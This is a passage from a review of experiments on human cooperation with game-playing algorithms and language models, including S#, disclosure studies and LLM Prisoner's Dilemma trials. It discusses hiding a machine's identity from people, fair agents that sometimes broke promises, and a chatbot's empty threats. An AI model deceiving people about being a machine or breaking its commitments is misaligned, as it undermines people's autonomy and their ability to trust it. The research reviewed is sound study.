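The claim that S# "rivals human cooperation" is only as impressive as the human cooperation it refers to. In the final study, messages doubled the share of rounds in which people reached the Nash bargaining solution, so without messages they missed it at least half the time. The people who could send messages had to use a vocabulary that the designers had written to express the strategies of S#. Crandall and colleagues point out that earlier research on cheap talk also used fixed lists. A shared list makes the comparison fair in one sense, since both players can say the same things, but the experiment doesn't show whether S# would match people who can talk normally.

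The 2015 results are mixed. In the maze, people who talked freely all reached cooperation, and S#- did slightly worse. In the Block Game, S#- did better than they did, and in the second half it also earned more on average. With 12 pairs in each condition, neither difference is large enough to be conclusive. The participants were also a narrow group. Those in the 2015 study came from the Masdar Institute community and had an average age of about 25 or 26.

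Five games is a small sample for an algorithm meant to work in any repeated game. Crandall and colleagues reply that they selected the games to represent different classes, and that S# performs well with other algorithms across all the two-action games, which gives them "some confidence" that the results will generalise. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because their own first study, with S++, showed that success with algorithms is a poor predictor of success with people.

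All the games had two players and perfect information, meaning that both players knew the rules and each other's payoffs and could see each other's moves. Crandall and colleagues argue that this class covers the vast majority of cooperation problems studied in psychology, economics and political science, though researchers in those fields often choose such games because they are simple. Crandall and colleagues list games with more players, hidden information or payoffs that change from round to round as future work. Each would test a different part of S#. With three players, for instance, punishing one defector may also hurt a partner who has kept the agreement. If a move is hidden, S# may be unable to detect whether its partner broke the agreement.

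## Later experiments on wording, disclosure and language models

The 2018 experiments turned all of S#'s messages on or off together, so they could not show whether people were responding to the plans in those messages, their tone, or the punishments that followed. Oudah and colleagues varied these separately in a follow-up study published the same year.

### Plans matter more than manners

They built eight programs by combining two ways of playing with four ways of talking. Half played as S# does. The rest used EEE#, which is EEE, one of the 25 algorithms in the contest, with the ability to send and read messages added. EEE# is more lenient than S#, because it often settles for an arrangement that gives its partner a far higher payoff than its own.

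The ways of talking came from popular advice and films:

- polite, with praise and no criticism, following Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*
- rude, after the bully Biff Tannen in *Back to the Future*
- factual, after Spock in *Star Trek*, with no emotions or opinions
- silent, although the program still read the partner's messages and took account of proposals

After punishing a partner, the polite version sent "I'm really sorry I had to do that." The rude version sent "THAT was exactly what the likes of u deserve."

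Ninety-six people each played four games of 50 rounds, all against S# or all against EEE#. Their partner talked in a different way in each game, and they did not know whether it was human. They could write anything except messages about who they were, whereas people in the main 2018 study had to choose messages from a fixed list.

The versions of the program that talked influenced their partners more than the silent version did, whatever their tone. Their partners cooperated more, and the talking versions earned more (p < 0.001 for both). The silent version could also act on a partner's proposals, but this was not enough to match those results.

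Among the talking programs, S# earned more than EEE#. After a partner exploited it, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#. People could often exploit EEE# without retaliation, so they earned more with it. But when the messages were polite or factual, participants rated S# as highly as EEE# and were about as keen to play with it again. A program can apparently punish people without losing their goodwill if it does not also insult them.

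The rude versions had more influence than the silent ones, and the silent versions earned a better reputation in only one comparison, the character ratings for EEE#. The polite and factual versions performed about equally on every measure, so compliments and apologies seem to add little once a program states its plans without being offensive.

Oudah and colleagues then tested the effect of plans with 48 people at Brigham Young University. They compared the polite S# with three versions that could neither state a plan nor understand one from the partner. The full version did better on all four measures of influence and popularity. Without plans, the polite version was statistically indistinguishable from the silent one. This fits the 2015 result that comments without plans did little for S#-. Because the three versions lacked both abilities, the second experiment cannot separate the effects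 of stating plans and understanding them. However, the version that listened but stayed silent performed weakly in the first experiment, which suggests that stating plans matters.

### Telling people that the partner is a machine

The participants in these experiments might have behaved differently if they had known they were playing a program. The main evidence on this comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, including Crandall and Rahwan. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, about half with another person and half with a bot. Within each half, they told some participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. This separated the effect of what people believed from the effect of how the partner played.

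People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The bots' advantage grew during the game, because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with bots held steady. But people cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even among people whose partners had made the same moves.

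Disclosure lowered cooperation with the bots by about ten percentage points, which cancelled their advantage. Cooperation with a partner known to be a bot eventually matched cooperation with a partner known to be human, but only because cooperation between humans had declined. Experience of the bot's play did not remove people's bias against it. This distrust probably cost people money, since those who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

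Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried a simple remedy with another 190 people, telling them that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat it like a human. The advice had essentially no effect on participants' behavior.

The bot in this experiment, S++, sends no messages. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, which made S++ less likely to keep trying for mutual cooperation. People's distrust can therefore make S++ less cooperative over time.

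The experiment does not show how disclosure would affect S#. Messages might help a machine win people over even when they know what it is, or people might give less weight to a machine's promises. The robot experiment by Whiting and colleagues suggests that messages can work on people who know they are dealing with a machine. But the researchers did not test an S# that could send messages while passing as human, so how much disclosure reduces cooperation with S# is unknown.

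Some of the apparent prejudice against machines may also arise because people assume that nobody loses money when they exploit a bot. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. It also reported an experiment in which 1,198 people chose how to divide money, in some cases after a move by their partner. The sharing rate was 29.9% with a human partner, but with a machine it depended on who received the machine's earnings.

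| Who receives the machine's earnings | Earlier studies (of 160) | Sharing rate in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% |
| An uninvolved person | 7 | 24.3% |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |
| Instructions do not say | 132 | 14.5% |

When people were not told who would receive the machine's earnings, they shared about as little as when the machine kept the money. The main text of the 2019 disclosure study does not mention who received the bot's earnings, so some of the ten-point loss might disappear if participants knew that a person would benefit. The effect could be smaller in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, because even a selfish player has reason to cooperate with a partner who may retaliate.

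### The argument over concealment

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues wrote after a public dispute about Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked appointments in a voice people could mistake for a human's. Critics called it deceitful, but the researchers asked whether people might accept some concealment in return for better cooperation.

They compared hiding a machine's identity to holding orchestra auditions behind a screen. The jury gives up information about the musician that could prejudice it, and so makes a better choice. People might likewise agree not to know whether they are dealing with a machine. But a machine cannot ask for permission each time, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to accept a general policy that lets machines sometimes deceive them without asking.

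The researchers did not endorse such a policy. They argued that the people affected must make the choice, since concealment would otherwise violate their autonomy and dignity. They also pointed out that the comparison with orchestras is imperfect, because a screen protects musicians from discrimination, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine. Efficiency is therefore the only benefit to weigh against the deception.

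Another difference is that a jury knows the screen is there, while people paired with the disguised bots were falsely told that their partner was human. Telling people that their partner could be either a human or a bot would be a closer equivalent.

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research suggesting that people may engage readily with an undisclosed machine at first, then lose trust if they come to see its behaviour as deceptive. The 2019 experiment measured cooperation within a single game, so it could not detect a later loss of trust. In their own experiment, Jiang and colleagues had 30 people play three 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against the same language model, GPT-4 Turbo. They described it as a person in one game, a rule-based program in another and a language model in the third. The description affected most of their measures of cooperation.

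Experiments with language models now offer some evidence that an openly artificial partner can do as well as a human. If so, there would be little reason to hide that the partner is artificial.

### Partners that can hold a conversation

A language model can write its own messages instead of choosing from a list of 19, as S# does, and it can interpret proposals made in ordinary language. Researchers have tested such models with people and with each other, as Pal did in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), but no published study appears to compare a language model directly with S#.

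*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports the closest test of the same idea. In the experiment, 234 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with either another person or GPT-5.2, which was openly identified as an AI chatbot. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each participant played seven games, and the chatbot kept no memory between them.

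| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation before the game produced nearly all of the effect. People who could talk cooperated at least as much with the chatbot as with another person. Cooperation was eight points higher with the chatbot, but this difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos therefore found no sign of the "machine penalty", the tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people.

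The two conditions in which people chatted with GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so differences between the student groups may have affected the comparisons. Such differences could plausibly explain the eight points, but hardly the rise from 49% to 84%. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it did not test whether talking helps more with a machine than with a person.

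GPT-5.2 was an easier partner than S#. It opened by cooperating in about 90% of games or more, whereas S# may begin by demanding the larger share. When cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first. The chatbot tended to retaliate, and its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat.

The chatbot's threats may have been less reliable than those of S#. Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if the other player did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. They attribute the empty threats to the human participants, but their counts suggest that the chatbot made most of them. The figure for threats is based on 108 threats in the condition with chat before every round, and human players made only about 14 of these.

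Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that agreeable machines are not always successful. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the students exchanged messages with a new partner before choosing. The partners were either people or agents based on GPT-4 that had been instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Selfish agents pursued their own score, cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and fair agents balanced their own interests with the common interest, leaning slightly towards their own.

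When the agents were labelled as machines, only the fair ones got as much cooperation as human partners did. People cooperated less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents kept their promises. People similarly exploited EEE#'s leniency. GPT-5.2 was also very cooperative, but people did not exploit it, perhaps because it played the same person again and could respond to a defection. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, partners changed each round, so people played a series of single games.

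The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and human cooperation was highest with agents that did so occasionally. Wang and colleagues describe this relationship as a correlation, and the fair agents differed from the others in more than their promise-keeping, so the finding does not establish that machines should occasionally break promises.

They also ran a version in which they told participants only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". The main results were the same, and the fair agents matched human partners without being presented as human.

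Language models do not reliably adjust their cooperation to whether they will meet a partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares several openly available models with people. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, which makes them easy to exploit, and one, Qwen, cooperated in every round. Another, Phi, cooperated more when partners changed (50%) than with a fixed partner (28%).

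More capable models may be less cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites 2025 research in which models built for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. But GPT-5.2, also a reasoning model, cooperated readily with people, so cooperation probably depends on the game and the instructions as well as the model.

Simpler learning algorithms have more trouble cooperating. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each move in each situation by trial and error. In all 12 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tested, people cooperated more than algorithms with standard settings, and significantly more in eight. Some algorithms learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so they alternated between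 mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Algorithms that explored more did better than people when the rewards of cooperation and the chance of another round were both very high. These results support Crandall's decision to give S# ready-made reciprocal strategies rather than leave it to discover them.

### What people have concluded from S#

In a university press release republished by Neuroscience News, Crandall said that S# is programmed not to lie and learns to maintain cooperation once it emerges. He said that about half of the human players had lied at some point. He suggested that because machines are often better at reaching compromises, they could teach people to do it better.

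The description of S# as honest needs qualifying, because S# can drop a plan and the promises that went with it. Keeping a strategy because it produces high payoffs is also different from learning that "moral characteristics are good", as Crandall put it. The S# experiments did not test the suggestion about teaching either. They measured how people played with S#, not whether those people later cooperated better with each other.

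Other researchers have sometimes claimed more for the algorithms than Crandall and colleagues did. Von Schenk and colleagues write that S++ and S# outperform humans at establishing and sustaining cooperation with people. "Cooperating with Machines" claims only that S# rivals humans at this, and the advantage S++ showed in 2019 disappeared when people knew it was a machine.

Anwar and Georgalos take the 2018 result as a sign that the ability to communicate, and not just sophisticated learning, may be critical to cooperation between people and machines. They add that a machine does not need human-like features or emotional language if it can agree on a rule and follow it. The factual version of S# supports this claim, since it did as well as the polite one. But S# earned more than EEE# when both sent the same kinds of messages, so how a machine plays still matters.

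Whiting and colleagues argue that a machine should weigh risk and fairness as people do, instead of looking only for the highest payoff. They describe two ways to do this. The machine could model human behaviour and adapt to it, though accurate models are hard to build and the machine might miss better arrangements. Alternatively, it could keep proposing the better arrangements in a way that makes them seem safer and more appealing to people.

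All of this advice assumes that more cooperation is better. Economists who study pricing algorithms often worry about cooperation, because two sellers that learn to cooperate can keep prices high at their customers' expense. Kasberger and colleagues started from research on such collusion. The 2018 paper's measure of mutual cooperation is based only on the two players' payoffs, so a successful price-fixing agreement would count as cooperation.
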